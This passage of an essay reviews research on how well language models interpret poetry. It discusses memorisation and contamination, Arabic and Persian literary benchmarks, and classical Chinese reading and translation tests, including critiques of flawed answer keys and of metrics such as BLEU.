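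The low scores for Saadi are harder to interpret. When Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh gave GPT-5.2 a choice between the real verse and two others by Saadi in the same metre, it chose correctly 85.5% of the time, or 78% after correction for guessing. It may have chosen some of these by noticing which verse followed best in sense and style. But GPT-5.2 may well have been trained on many verses that it could not recite.

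Post-training may also keep a model from reciting text it has memorized. The base version of Gemma 2 9B completed 20.6% of the Shakespeare pairs, while the instruction-tuned version completed 4.6%. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.3% to 2.0%. The comparison is tentative because the two kinds of model had to be prompted differently, but it suggests that a chatbot's failure to recite a poem is poor evidence that the poem was not in its training data.

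### Detecting recalled commentary

Training data often includes lines of poetry within discussions of them. In Dolma, Walsh and colleagues found lines from 200 of their poems on eNotes, a study-guide website, and lines from 127 on Semantic Scholar, which indexes academic papers. They also tested whether memorisation helped models name a poem's form, such as sonnet or elegy. GPT-4 was much better at identifying blank verse in poems it had memorised than in those it had not (0.75 against 0.36, where 1 is perfect), but slightly worse with prose poems (0.79 against 0.87). The researchers call the results inconclusive. Famous poems may also be more typical of their form, and naming a form requires much less than interpreting a poem.

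Developers try to remove test questions from training data, mostly by searching for matching strings of words, but this misses paraphrases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, collected training items that had the same content as questions in two programming tests but different wording. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of them. The researchers then trained the model Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in a set of reasoning puzzles. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had not seen.

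Nobody has repeated this experiment with poems, but commentary seems even harder to filter out. The web contains many rewordings of the same few explanations of Sonnet 73, and matching words would not find them all. The gain on unseen puzzles also suggests that training on many study guides could improve a model's answers about poems the guides don't mention.

Thai and Iyyer (2025), in *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, gave models a whole novel and a passage of published criticism with its quotation removed, and asked for the missing quotation. A model could answer from memory, without consulting the novel, if it had memorised the criticism or if the quotation was familiar enough. Thai and Iyyer tried to filter out such cases, along with other faulty ones, and kept 292 from a collection of 78,000 examples.

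The most direct test of recalled commentary concerns the novelist Cormac McCarthy, whose prose often echoes the King James Bible. Cameron (2026), in *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify any allusions in 13 short passages. Six were by McCarthy, three with allusions that scholars had documented and three with echoes that Cameron could not find in the scholarship. Another language model had written the other seven in McCarthy's style just before the test, four with a planted biblical echo and three without.

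All three models found all four planted echoes. One passage had God numbering the hairs of sparrows instead of people, and GPT-5 pointed out the change. With hedged answers counted as half, the models scored 6 out of 9 on the documented allusions and 7.5 out of 9 on the undocumented ones, going by the results for each passage. They did worst on an allusion that critics have discussed a lot. The clocks in *The Road* stop at 1:17, which some readers take as a reference to Revelation 1:17. GPT-5 and Claude missed it, and Gemini mentioned it only tentatively.

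Cameron concludes that the models were comparing texts rather than recalling scholarship. The planted echoes show that a model can find an allusion without any commentary on the passage. The comparison between the groups is weaker evidence, because the planted echoes used recognisable biblical phrases, while the clocks depend on a number. Finding "of few days and full of trouble" in a new paragraph also requires good recall of the Book of Job. A model that can find allusions without commentary may still use commentary when it is available, as it is for famous poems.

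A shared mistake would be better evidence of copying. Empson put choirboys in the ruined monastery, where monks would have sung. A model that did the same would probably be repeating him or someone who had read him.

### Four ways to keep recall out of a test

A poem written after a model's training ended cannot have been in the training data, and neither can any commentary on it. Ichien and colleagues used two such poems. This protection is temporary, because later models may be trained on the poem. If a new poem uses a conventional metaphor, such as death as winter, a model can explain it using remarks critics have made about many older poems. A new poem also cannot test archaic language unless the poet imitates an older style.

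Little-known texts in translation, such as the Serbian metaphors, can be old, and there is less commentary for a model to repeat. But it is hard to show that a text was absent from a model's training data. Although GPT-4 failed to supply missing lines from the Serbian poems, the results for Saadi show that such a failure is weak evidence. Translators also do some of the interpreting. A translator of Sonnet 73 might have to decide whether "choirs" means a place or a group of singers, and would probably modernize the old words. Obscure poems in their original language avoid the problem of translation. D'Souza and Mimno's collection includes "Lines to Grief" by Ann Eliza Bleecker, an eighteenth-century American poet who has attracted far less commentary than Shakespeare.

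Unpublished poems supplied by the poets themselves are the least likely to have existing commentary. The poet can also say what the poem was meant to express, and in *Can ChatGPT Really Understand Modern Chinese Poetry?* (2026) poets judged GPT-4's interpretations on that basis. However, such poems are few and nearly always contemporary. Critics may already have described the poet's habits when discussing published work, and the poems stop being a safe test once they are published.

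The remaining method is to alter a famous passage so that the usual answer is wrong, as one test does with *Hamlet*. *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2024) did this with novels by replacing a speaker's name in a passage with one that appears nowhere in the book, then asking Llama 3 who was speaking. A model relying on memory would give the original name instead of the new one. *LastingBench* (2025) applies the idea more generally, by rewriting the evidence for an answer so that it contradicts what the model has memorised.

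For Sonnet 73, a researcher could change the line to "Bright new-built choirs, where still the sweet birds sing". A model that went on explaining the ruined monasteries might be relying on memory. It might also have taken the new line for a misprint and explained the original, as a sensible reader could, because the new line doesn't fit the yellow leaves around it. Students in the Serbian study did something similar when they interpreted reversed metaphors as if they had not been reversed. An alteration therefore has to make sense in the poem, which takes a skilled writer. Even then, a correct answer shows only that the model noticed the change, and its account of the other thirteen lines may still repeat what critics have written.

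Testing whether a text's age makes it harder for a model to interpret requires obscure old poems or altered famous ones, because new and unpublished poems rarely use archaic language. The two methods would work best together. A researcher could ask a model about a famous sonnet, an altered version of it and a forgotten sonnet from the same decade. If the model did well only on the first, recall would be the likely reason.

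### When recall is part of reading

It would be unfair to dismiss a model's explanation merely because part of it came from critics, since human readers also learn their interpretations from commentary. Few people who connect Sonnet 73 with the monasteries thought of the link themselves, and Paulin's Catholic reading starts from a remark by Empson.

Some poems cannot be understood without recall. Cameron gives the example of the Greek poet Mimnermus, who took a phrase about the spreading dawn from the *Iliad* and applied it to the sun, apparently expecting his audience to remember Homer. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh treat the ability to finish a verse by Hafez as a useful skill, because Iranians often begin a couplet and expect the listener to complete it. The critic Jonathan Culler made students at Cornell University learn poems by heart. *Memorizing poetry* (Culler, 2023) presents a poem as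 something to perform and repeat as well as interpret.

Memorising a poem means something slightly different for a student than for a model. In the essay *The Model Cannot Hold* (November 2026), Sumner points out that "memory" comes from a Latin word for being mindful, and that the term has covered both storing information and having something in mind. A student who knows a sonnet by heart can keep returning to a line that doesn't fit an explanation. Whether a model does anything comparable is an open question, but its answers can at least show whether it has checked an explanation against the poem's words.

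Recalling an old sense of "late", a source in Homer or an earlier critic's suggestion is a legitimate part of reading if the reader then checks it against the poem. Recall replaces reading when the explanation would stay the same even if the poem said something else. Many students also explain poems this way, which is one reason teachers set poems that the class has not studied.

Whether a model is interpreting a poem or recalling what critics have said about it matters more for some uses than for others. A reader puzzled by Sonnet 73 is well served by an accurate summary of the criticism, preferably one that credits the critics. But an archivist with an unstudied manuscript poem needs to know how well the model interprets poems that nobody has explained, and its score on Shakespeare doesn't show that.

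## Arabic poems from twelve historical periods, and Persian exam questions

Formal Arabic has changed slowly enough that old and modern poems can be compared within one language. An educated reader can follow much of the grammar of a sixth-century ode but needs a commentary for many of its words. If age alone makes poems harder for language models, the models' explanations should get worse as the poems get older.

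*Fann or Flop* (Alghallabi, Thawkar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,984 Arabic poems from twelve periods and fourteen genres, including praise, satire, love and elegy. Models scored lowest on the oldest poems by one of the two main measures, but the differences are very small, the poems labelled modern are not very modern, and some of the reference explanations are badly wrong.

### Explaining a poem verse by verse

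The researchers took the poems from an online archive and discarded duplicates and any whose poet or period was unclear. They tested 14 models from 2023 to 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and four built mainly for Arabic. They asked the models to explain every verse in two to four sentences of formal Arabic, covering its literal and figurative meaning and naming devices such as metaphor and pun. If a verse could mean several things, the model had to give only the clearest one. This rule would have excluded a reading like Empson's of the bare ruined choirs, which depends on keeping several meanings in mind.

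Software then compared each answer with the reference explanation. One measure, BERTScore, represents the words of both texts as lists of numbers and calculates how similar they are, with 1 for identical texts. Another, entailment, estimates whether the reference explanation implies what the model wrote. GPT-4o, given the reference explanation, also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the poem and for fluency.

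Three native speakers with expertise in Arabic literature and linguistics rated the depth of the interpretations out of 10. They agreed closely on a random tenth of the data, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.877, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored highest at 7.52, then GPT-4o-mini (7.50), Gemini 2.5 Flash (7.22) and Llama 3.3 70B (7.20). The four Arabic models scored lower, from 5.35 for Jais down to 2.88 for Fanar-Star.

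The human ratings and GPT-4o's ratings sometimes disagree sharply. Llama 3.3 scored almost as high as the best models for depth, but GPT-4o gave it only 2.51 out of 5 for faithfulness. DeepSeek-V3 scored much lower for depth (4.75) and higher for faithfulness (3.36). The human marking scheme may explain part of the disagreement, because it gave only one of its ten points for literal accuracy, compared with three for style and two for clear, well-organised Arabic. An explanation could therefore misread a poem's literal meaning and still score well. The human raters may also have recognised good answers that differed from a faulty reference.

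### Scores by period

The published tables give scores for each model in each period. The averages below cover all 14 models for similarity but only nine for entailment, because the other five have suspect entailment scores. Fanar-Star, Qwen-3 and Aya-Expanse have identical scores, to four decimal places, in all twelve periods, and so do the two DeepSeek models. Different models would not match this closely by chance, so these rows probably contain copying errors.

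| Period | Poems | Similarity (BERTScore) | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Islamic | 374 | 0.610 | 0.600 |
| Transitional | 383 | 0.614 | 0.613 |
| Early Islamic | 294 | 0.616 | 0.649 |
| Umayyad | 568 | 0.611 | 0.594 |
| Between the two dynasties | 321 | 0.622 | 0.604 |
| Abbasid | 2,342 | 0.619 | 0.612 |
| Fatimid | 409 | 0.616 | 0.635 |
| Andalusian | 446 | 0.618 | 0.650 |
| Ayyubid | 413 | 0.621 | 0.619 |
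| Mamluk | 408 | 0.630 | 0.666 |
| Ottoman | 326 | 0.624 | 0.660 |
| Modern | 700 | 0.619 | 0.610 |

Pre-Islamic poems have the lowest average similarity, and nine of the 14 models scored lowest on them, including one tie. But the average for modern poems is only 0.009 higher, while the best and worst models' overall scores differ by about 0.10. On entailment, Umayyad poems (661–750) score lowest, and only one of the nine models scored lowest on the pre-Islamic ones. Early Islamic poems score higher than modern ones.

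Alghallabi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and the Gemini models do consistently well, while open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Aya-Expanse struggle with the oldest poems. Their similarity scores do not support this contrast. GPT-4o scored 0.020 lower on pre-Islamic poems than on modern ones, a slightly larger drop than Aya-Expanse's 0.018 or DeepSeek-V3's 0.014. Some overall scores in the tables also fall outside the range of the model's scores by period. Llama 3.3 has an overall similarity score of 0.639 but scored no higher than 0.594 in any period, and ALLaM and AceGPT have overall scores below their lowest score for any period.

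A poem's period is a poor guide to the age of its language. All 700 modern poems are by two Egyptians, Ahmed Shawqi and Hafiz Ibrahim, who both died in 1932. They were neoclassical poets who used traditional metres and much traditional vocabulary, so the comparison includes hardly any poetry in present-day Arabic. If old language is difficult for models, some of Shawqi's poems should be difficult too.

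Baha al-Din Zuhayr wrote 368 of the 408 Mamluk poems, and critics have long praised his plain, conversational style. The high scores for that period may therefore be due more to his style than to when the poems were written. The only poet in the period "between the two dynasties", the Umayyads and the Abbasids, is Bashshar ibn Burd, who died in the 780s. The researchers date this period to 1258–1517, about five centuries too late. The table above lists it in the correct chronological order.

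### An ode that defeated the answer key

Imru' al-Qays composed the most famous pre-Islamic ode in the sixth century. In its opening lines, the speaker asks two companions to stop and weep with him at a deserted campsite where he once loved a woman. He names the places around it, al-Dakhul, Hawmal, Tudih and al-Miqrat. The traces of the camp survive, although the south and north winds have woven sand across them. Antelope droppings lie about the enclosures and hollows like peppercorns.

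Most of this is missing from the reference explanation, which describes a substantial ruin instead of a nomads' abandoned camp. Tudih, which resembles an Arabic verb for making something clear, is taken to mean that the site has clear features, and al-Miqrat becomes the road to the house. The weaving from south and north becomes the size and solid construction of the house, and the droppings become traces of the building.

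These glosses fit the poem poorly. Tudih and al-Miqrat continue the list of places from the previous line, and droppings are not part of a building. The mistake about the droppings may come from the word for antelopes, "aram", which can also mean stones set up as waymarks. "Choirs" in Shakespeare's Sonnet 73 can be misread in the same way.

Alghallabi and colleagues also had GPT-4o produce an English version of this sample. It translated the second verse poorly, rendering al-Miqrat as "the reading", which has a similar root in Arabic. But its explanation treats Tudih and al-Miqrat as names and mentions both the winds and the deer droppings, so it is more accurate on these details than the key the researchers used to mark models. A model that gave the same explanation in the test could have lost marks for it.

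Other printed samples contain similar mistakes. In a satire by al-Farazdaq, the speaker tells a woman to head for her people's land. The key's reading, that the poem compares the land to a mother, confuses the verb with "my mother", which is spelled the same. The grammatical ending on "land" rules this out because it marks the word as the object of a verb. In a poem about the lost power of King al-Harith, the key gives "victory" as the meaning of a tribe's "goats". GPT-4o's answer, that the goats are a metaphor for wealth the tribe kept for itself, is much closer to the poem's meaning.

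The strangest case is a bawdy poem that advises a man to avoid the pious, befriend libertines and roam the streets with an erection. The key defines the vulgar word for his penis as his weapon or strength and the word for "erect" as "clear", and presents the poem as a call to resist injustice. Modesty might explain an annotator's euphemism, but not why the whole interpretation changed to match it.

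It is unclear who wrote the explanations in the key. Alghallabi and colleagues describe them as human-written and report that native speakers with relevant knowledge verified every sample. The project page, *Fann Or Flop?* (2025), calls them "expert-annotated", but the paper does not identify the writers or explain how they worked. All 15 sample explanations from the collection that the paper prints begin with a promise to explain each verse separately, usually with "I will" or "we will". Chatbots typically begin their replies this way. Human annotators could have followed a template, but a language model may well have drafted the explanations, which would also explain some of the mistakes.

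Fifteen samples are too few to estimate how often the key is wrong. But if the key is worse for older poems, even a model that explained every poem perfectly would score lower on the oldest ones. A model that made the same mistakes as the key would score higher.

### Why an old poem might be hard

An old poem might be hard for a model for at least five reasons. Some of its words may have dropped out of use, and others may have changed meaning. Its metaphors may be dense. It may depend on places, customs or stories that the original audience knew. The model may also have been trained on little text from the period, or little commentary on it.

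The ode's first three verses involve several of these at once. A reader needs geography to recognise Tudih, vocabulary to recognise the antelopes, and a grasp of metaphor to see that winds can weave. A lack of commentary is probably not the problem, because scholars have been explaining this ode for more than a thousand years. A score for the whole answer would not show whether a model had failed on geography, vocabulary or metaphor.

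*Fann or Flop* cannot separate the five causes. The researchers did not count rare words, changed senses or metaphors, and the periods differ in their poets and mix of genres as well as their age. Human raters marked literal meaning, cultural context and style separately, which could have helped separate the causes. If the marks for literal meaning fell most in the oldest poems, for example, vocabulary would be a likely cause. But the paper reports only one total per model, with no breakdown by criterion or period.

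The results offer some weak evidence that scarce commentary is not the main difficulty. Most of the early Islamic poems are by minor figures, many of whom contributed fewer than ten poems each. Nearly all of the Umayyad poems are by Jarir, al-Farazdaq and al-Akhtal, three of the most famous poets in Arabic. If a lack of commentary were the main difficulty, models should have scored lower on the early Islamic poems, but they scored higher on both measures. However, the early poems might be shorter or plainer, and the quality of the key might differ between the two groups.

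A better experiment would keep the poem the same and vary the help the model gets. Researchers could ask the model to explain the ode with no notes, then with a glossary of old words, then with notes on the places and customs as well. If the glossary fixed most of the errors, vocabulary was the main problem. Any errors that remained with all the notes would more likely come from the metaphors. The same method would work for comparing classical with modern Chinese. It needs far fewer than 6,984 poems, but it does need an answer key written by people who know the poems well.

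### Persian exam questions

School exams already divide literary knowledge into separate skills. In *PersLitEval*, Niazi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) collected 4,514 multiple-choice questions from preparation materials for the Konkur, Iran's university entrance exam. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The researchers tested six models with ten sets of instructions, some of which included definitions of literary terms, warnings about common errors or three example questions.

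Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. Its reported score of 45.07% is the plain average of its scores in eight categories, some of them very small. Counting every question equally, it got about 51% right, or 35% after correction for guessing. On the same plain average, GPT-4o scored 41.98% and Grok 4 Fast came last with 30.39%. These are Gemini's scores by skill:

| Skill | Questions | Basic instructions | Corrected for guessing | Best of all instructions |
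|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching verses by meaning | 1,031 | 67.4% | 57% | 72.8% |
| Main message | 1,107 | 58.5% | 45% | 66.6% |
| Vocabulary | 104 | 57.7% | 44% | 58.7% |
| Grammar | 927 | 40.5% | 21% | 45.6% |
| Word formation | 430 | 37.0% | 16% | 39.3% |
| Literary devices | 151 | 28.5% | 5% | 46.4% |
| Spelling | 88 | 25.0% | 0% | 40.9% |
| Other or mixed | 676 | 46.1% | 28% | 48.5% |

Gemini was much better at recognising what verses mean than at naming their literary devices. Its score of 28.5% on devices is not clearly better than guessing, because there were only 151 questions. One question asks which of four verses lacks a perfect homonym pun, in which a word is repeated with a different meaning. One of the verses repeats "dara", which can be the name of King Darius or mean "possessing". A reader might understand that verse without knowing the Iranian textbook term for the pun,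 or might know the term and still miss the second meaning.

Much of Gemini's trouble seems to have been with the exam's terminology. Adding definitions raised its score on devices from 28.5% to 40.4%. Three worked examples with experts' explanations, plus a request to justify the answer, raised it to 46.4%, which is still low. The researchers attributed 69 of the 87 remaining errors to choosing the wrong device. Another 16 were on questions that the researchers themselves had put in the wrong category.

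The questions on meaning are closer to literary interpretation, but they require only fairly small decisions. One main-message question pairs each of four verses with a short label, such as "reproach for faithlessness" or "ease in poverty", and asks which label is wrong. The researchers examined 50 of Gemini's errors in this category and judged that it had misunderstood the meaning in 42. It often grasped the general topic but missed a finer distinction, such as the difference between a cause and a result, or between preferring one thing and rejecting the other.

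The Persian exam has a separate category for vocabulary, which the Arabic test lacked. In one example, the model must choose the option that correctly defines four words, including "khor", which here means an inlet of the sea. Gemini did about as well on vocabulary questions as on main-message questions, so there is no sign that old words were a special weakness. But the two kinds of question use different material, and a single old word in a verse could still cause a wrong answer on a main-message question without this being visible in the scores.

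Niazi and colleagues found that Gemini scored slightly lower on meaning when asked to reason step by step. Its score for matching verses fell from 67.4% to 65.5%. This is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps, because the model was told to answer first and reason afterwards, so the visible reasoning came too late to affect its choice. The researchers also told models to translate the question into English internally before answering, and Gemini's score for matching verses fell to the same 65.5%. They take the lower scores as confirmation that Persian poetic meaning cannot be recovered through English. A drop of two points is weak support for that claim, especially as nobody could check whether the model had translated anything.

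The study has no human scores, so it is hard to say how good 67% is. The Konkur is a competitive exam, and many of its candidates might do worse. The questions were publicly available online, but the low scores suggest the models had not memorised most of the answers. None of the six models is current, and later ones may do much better.

### Comparing exam questions with free explanation

Unlike the Arabic scores, the Persian questions can show that a model has trouble with a particular skill. They are also easy to mark, and a wrong answer in the key affects only one question, whereas a wrong reference explanation can affect the marks for a whole poem. But exam questions only require a model to recognise a good answer, because the question writer has already decided which feature of the verse matters and supplied four possible answers.

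In a free explanation, a model has to select what to discuss and can leave out what it can't interpret. The Arabic instructions included naming rhetorical devices, but a model could name an obvious simile and skip a difficult pun. An exam can test the pun directly. This may be one reason why Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 7.22 out of 10 for its Arabic explanations but did badly on Persian devices, although the results can't be compared directly because the tests differ in language and marking.

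Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh collected couplet-by-couplet prose paraphrases of Persian ghazals, which are short lyric poems. A marker could check the literal sense of a model's explanation against these paraphrases before judging its treatment of imagery, so that fluent writing doesn't hide a basic mistake.

The two methods would also work well together on Imru' al-Qays's ode. A four-option question about what lies scattered around the camp would quickly test whether a model understood the word for droppings. The droppings show that wild animals now live where the woman used to. To find out whether the model understood this, someone who knows the poem would have to ask it to explain the droppings in its own words.

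## Classical Chinese texts read, translated and reconstructed

Old and new writing differ more sharply in Chinese than in Arabic. For over two thousand years, Chinese authors used classical Chinese for formal writing, and it grew steadily more distant from everyday speech. In the early twentieth century, writers switched to a written language close to speech. Readers today recognise most of the characters in an eighth-century poem but can easily misunderstand it.

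*Native Chinese Reader* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes some of the obstacles to reading classical Chinese. Most classical words are a single character, and the same character can act as a noun, verb or adjective. The character that now means only "east" means "advance eastward" in one classical sentence about a river. Classical authors also left out subjects and objects that readers could infer. Other characters have changed meaning, and *From Shijing to English and German* (Jiao and Sun, 2026) gives examples from the *Book of Songs*, the oldest collection of Chinese poetry. The character that now means "return" can mean that a woman marries, and one that now means "tiny" can mean "dusk".

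### A couplet by Wang Changling

Wang Changling, a poet of the eighth century, wrote a four-line poem about a young wife who knows nothing of sorrow. On a spring day she dresses up and climbs a tower. The poem ends:

忽见陌头杨柳色，
悔教夫婿觅封侯。

Character by character, this is roughly "suddenly see path-side willow colour, regret make husband seek marquis-title". Neither line has a subject, so the reader has to remember the wife from the start of the poem. The second character of the second line means "let" or "make" here, but it now usually means "teach", so a modern reader could think she regrets teaching her husband something. Seeking the title of marquis means going to win honours in war, so her husband is away on the frontier.

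The willows are harder to interpret, because neither line explains why seeing them causes regret. The word for willow, *liǔ*, sounds much like *liú*, "to stay", and *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (Ma, Yao and Haensch, 2025) describes the tree as a standard sign of parting. Green willows are also a sign of spring, which the wife is spending alone, and the couplet works because this cheerful view reminds her of who is missing.

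*Fùxì* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests of classical Chinese, includes a modern Chinese translation that uses 37 characters for these 14. It adds the word "she", the detail that the husband joined the army on the frontier, and a statement that melancholy wells up in the wife's heart. The translation is accurate, but a reader who didn't know what willows signify would learn what the wife feels without learning why.

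Language models may have trouble with this association too. Ma and colleagues had six small open models write 15,000 poems in the style of the Tang dynasty (618–907), when Wang lived. The poems linked wild geese with sadness, as the tradition does, but none of the models linked willows with it. This is only indirect evidence about reading, because a model might recognise the association in Wang's poem without using it in its own. It is also not a mistake to put a willow in a happy spring poem.

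### Twenty-one tasks, from multiple choice to rebuilding a poem

*Fùxì* has 21 tasks. Zhao and colleagues gave them to 17 models, including GPT-4o and several Chinese models of the same generation. Some tasks concern traditional medicine or composing new verse. These are the results for five models on the tasks closest to literary reading:

| Task | GPT-4o | Qwen-Max | GLM-4-Plus | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 8B |
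|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice on passages | 66.3% | 86.0% | 82.3% | 83.0% | 30.0% |
| Multiple choice on idioms | 86.0% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 85.8% | 61.7% |
| Finding loan characters | 26.8% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 31.6% | 2.2% |
| Naming the source of a verse | 24.0% | 58.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% | 0.3% |
| Rebuilding a poem | 36.3% | 73.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% | 1.0% |
| Translating verse (BLEU) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
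| Translating prose (BLEU) | 19.9 | 22.9 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 9.9 |
| Poetry appreciation (BLEU) | 4.9 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 |

BLEU measures how many short runs of words or characters an answer shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores in the last three rows are not percentages of correct answers.

A sample passage question uses Han Yu's essay on teachers, from around 800, and asks which of four summaries is wrong. The wrong one takes a principle from the essay's opening and attaches it to a later paragraph about Confucius. A reader must follow the argument to spot the error, but the summaries are in modern Chinese and the essay is a school classic that teachers have explained many times.

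The loan characters test knowledge of old language more directly. Classical authors sometimes wrote one character in place of another that sounded similar, as if an English author wrote "sun" for "son". In one question, a character pronounced *wéi* stands for *wěi*, "false". The best model found fewer than half of these substitutions, although it answered 86% of the passage questions correctly. A model can evidently follow a passage well enough to choose among four summaries without identifying every loan character in it.

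Zhao and colleagues emphasise a gap between comprehension and generation. The 17 models average 69.4% on multiple-choice questions and 26.9% on open questions, a difference of 42.5 percentage points. Correcting the multiple-choice score for guessing lowers it to 59% and the gap to 32 points. Much of the remaining gap reflects the difference between recognising facts and recalling them. The open questions include naming the author of a book from its title alone, which involves no reading, and the best model did this correctly only 30% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B did almost as well on rebuilding poems, which also requires writing, as on the passages.

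The results for composing new verse are also unclear. Qwen-Max scored 96.6% at supplying the second line of a couplet, but the lines were marked mainly on whether they had the right number of characters. It scored 25.7% at writing lyrics to fit a traditional tune pattern.

Poetry appreciation is the task closest to interpretation, but its scores are the least useful. Models discussed the imagery, style and feeling of 109 poems, and software compared each answer with a single reference essay of about 1,300 characters. Two good essays on the same poem may share hardly any phrases, so GLM-4-Plus's score of 8.5 doesn't show whether its essays were poor or just different from the references.

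### Recognising a poem from its translation

In the reconstruction task, a model receives a modern Chinese translation of a poem and must supply the original. Zhao and colleagues describe this as extremely easy for people but report no human scores. It can only be easy for people who already know the poem, because nobody could recover its exact words from the meaning alone.

The printed example is a lyric by the eleventh-century poet Yan Shu about a new song, a cup of wine and swallows that seem familiar. GPT-4o reproduced it exactly. GPT-4o-mini got most of the words right but credited the poem to someone else and described the wine as old. Qwen2.5-72B paraphrased the first half and reproduced the more famous second half word for word. GLM-4-9B produced a different poet's line about swallows.

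In the last answer, the model found something relevant in the translation but recalled the wrong poem. A correct answer requires both matching the modern sentences to the old ones and remembering the poem. A wrong answer could come from failing at either, so this task alone is a poor measure of comprehension.

An earlier test, *CCPM* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), used multiple choice, so it did not require recall. It gave a model the modern translation of a classical line of verse and asked which of four similar lines matched it. One translation describes someone who has been ill all his life and climbs a high terrace alone. The correct line contains "a hundred years", an expression for a lifetime, while one wrong option has "one spring" instead. Li and colleagues trained a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018 that could not have written explanations of the lines, on about 22,000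 such questions. It answered 85% of new questions correctly, or 80% after correction for guessing.

### Translation as evidence of understanding

Translation seems a better test, because the model has to state what each line means, but it is hard to score. Llama 3.1 8B did little better than guessing on the *Fùxì* passages, yet its BLEU score for translating verse was more than twice GPT-4o's. When Zhao and colleagues showed it five examples first, its score rose to 55, while GLM-4-Plus reached only 16. These scores don't show that Llama understood the poems best, because a line can be translated in many ways and BLEU rewards wording that matches the reference translation.

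This also makes it hard to interpret comparisons with specialised models. *Efficiently Building a Domain-Specific Large Language Model from Scratch* (2025) reports that AI Taiyan, a model built for classical Chinese, scored 36.8 on 100 passages, against GPT-4's 25.1. AI Taiyan may have understood more of the passages or learned the usual style of published translations. Specialised training does not always help. Xunzi-Qwen2-7B, another model for classical texts, got 45% on the *Fùxì* passages, while the general-purpose Qwen2-7B got 77%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the extra training damaged the specialised model's ability to follow instructions.

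Jiao and Sun developed a better way to mark translations. An expert listed 1,195 difficult expressions in 160 poems from the *Book of Songs*, including loan characters, names of objects and words that have changed meaning, and gave acceptable English and German renderings of each. Software then checked whether a model's translation contained one of these renderings in about the right place.

Gemini 2.5 Pro translated 61% of the expressions acceptably into English, DeepSeek-3.1 51%, GPT-5 48% and Llama 3.1 8B 23%. These figures are probably too low, because a correct synonym missing from the list of accepted translations counted as an error. But they still help identify the better translations, since on 60 poems they correlated at 0.82 with experts' accuracy ratings, compared with 0.22 for BLEU.

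All seven models scored lower in German, with Gemini falling to 55% and DeepSeek to 39%. The Chinese poems were the same, so the drop probably has more to do with writing German, or with the German word list, than with reading Chinese. In a stanza about a rainbow and a woman who leaves her family to marry, Gemini's English version was nearly perfect, but its German version missed the marriage. A mistranslation therefore doesn't prove that a model misunderstood the original.

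An accurate translation does not prove that the model interpreted the text, since it may have recalled a published translation. The *Book of Songs* has had a complete English translation since at least 1871. Jiao and Sun looked for signs of memorised translations in two of the models and found none, but they could not check the closed models. They argue that repeating a published translation would not automatically earn a high score, but it would surely help, since a good one should contain many of the accepted words.

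Translation into English is stronger evidence that a model has understood the grammar than translation into modern Chinese, although it also demands good English. An English translator of Wang's couplet has to decide who sees the willows and whether the husband has already left. A translator into modern Chinese can leave some of this open by copying characters. The *Fùxì* translation keeps the two characters for receiving the title of marquis unchanged, and a model could do the same without knowing what they meant.

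A correct translation shows that the model, or a translator it learned from, has worked out the literal sense. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Translating Classical Chinese Poetry*, also judge fluency and elegance, which are qualities of the translation and may have little to do with understanding the original. These criteria don't cover what a critic would discuss in Wang's poem. The same translation would fit whether the poem is gently mocking a wife who wanted a title in the family or criticising the wars that took her husband away.

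### New poems in old forms

Models have an advantage with the most famous classical Chinese poems, as they do with Shakespeare's sonnets. *Understanding Literary Texts by LLMs* (Zhao, Wang and Wang, 2024) gave an early sign of this by measuring how well MOSS, a Chinese model, could predict poems from different centuries. Perplexity, which is lower when a text is easier to predict, averaged 4.9 for the eighth-century poet Du Fu and 8.9 for the nineteenth-century poet Zheng Zhen. The difference is probably due to Du Fu's much greater fame.

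*Neo-Classic* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) separates classical form from a poem's age by using recent poems in classical forms. It collects 1,406 poems that 30 members of university poetry societies wrote between 2010 and December 2025. Of these, 628 are *shi*, which mostly have lines of equal length, and 778 are *ci*, lyrics that follow the pattern of a traditional tune. All follow the classical rules of tone and rhyme. About a fifth have modern subjects, including a withdrawn job offer and the last metro train of the night.

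The tests have five kinds of task. Models must name a poem's author from four candidates, identify the tune pattern of a *ci*, fill in a missing two-character word, find the other half of a couplet, or put shuffled lines back in order. Zhang and colleagues set similar questions on poems from the Tang and Song dynasties, which together ran from 618 to 1279. In this table, each model's score on old poems comes first and its score on new ones second:

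| Task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max | Human experts, new poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author, with three examples of each | 80% → 37% | 60% → 32% | 70% → 39% | 65% |
| Tune pattern | 67% → 45% | 39% → 36% | 47% → 33% | 88% |
| Missing word | 80% → 58% | 71% → 42% | 77% → 52% | 65% |
| Other half of a parallel couplet | 88% → 72% | 83% → 68% | 81% → 72% | 97% |
| Order of four lines | 48% → 27% | 38% → 41% | 43% → 32% | 62% |
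| Order of eight lines | 20% → 1% | 35% → 3% | 3% → 1% | 48% (with guidance) |

Random guessing would score 25% on the first four tasks, about 4% on ordering four lines and almost 0% on ordering eight. The models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

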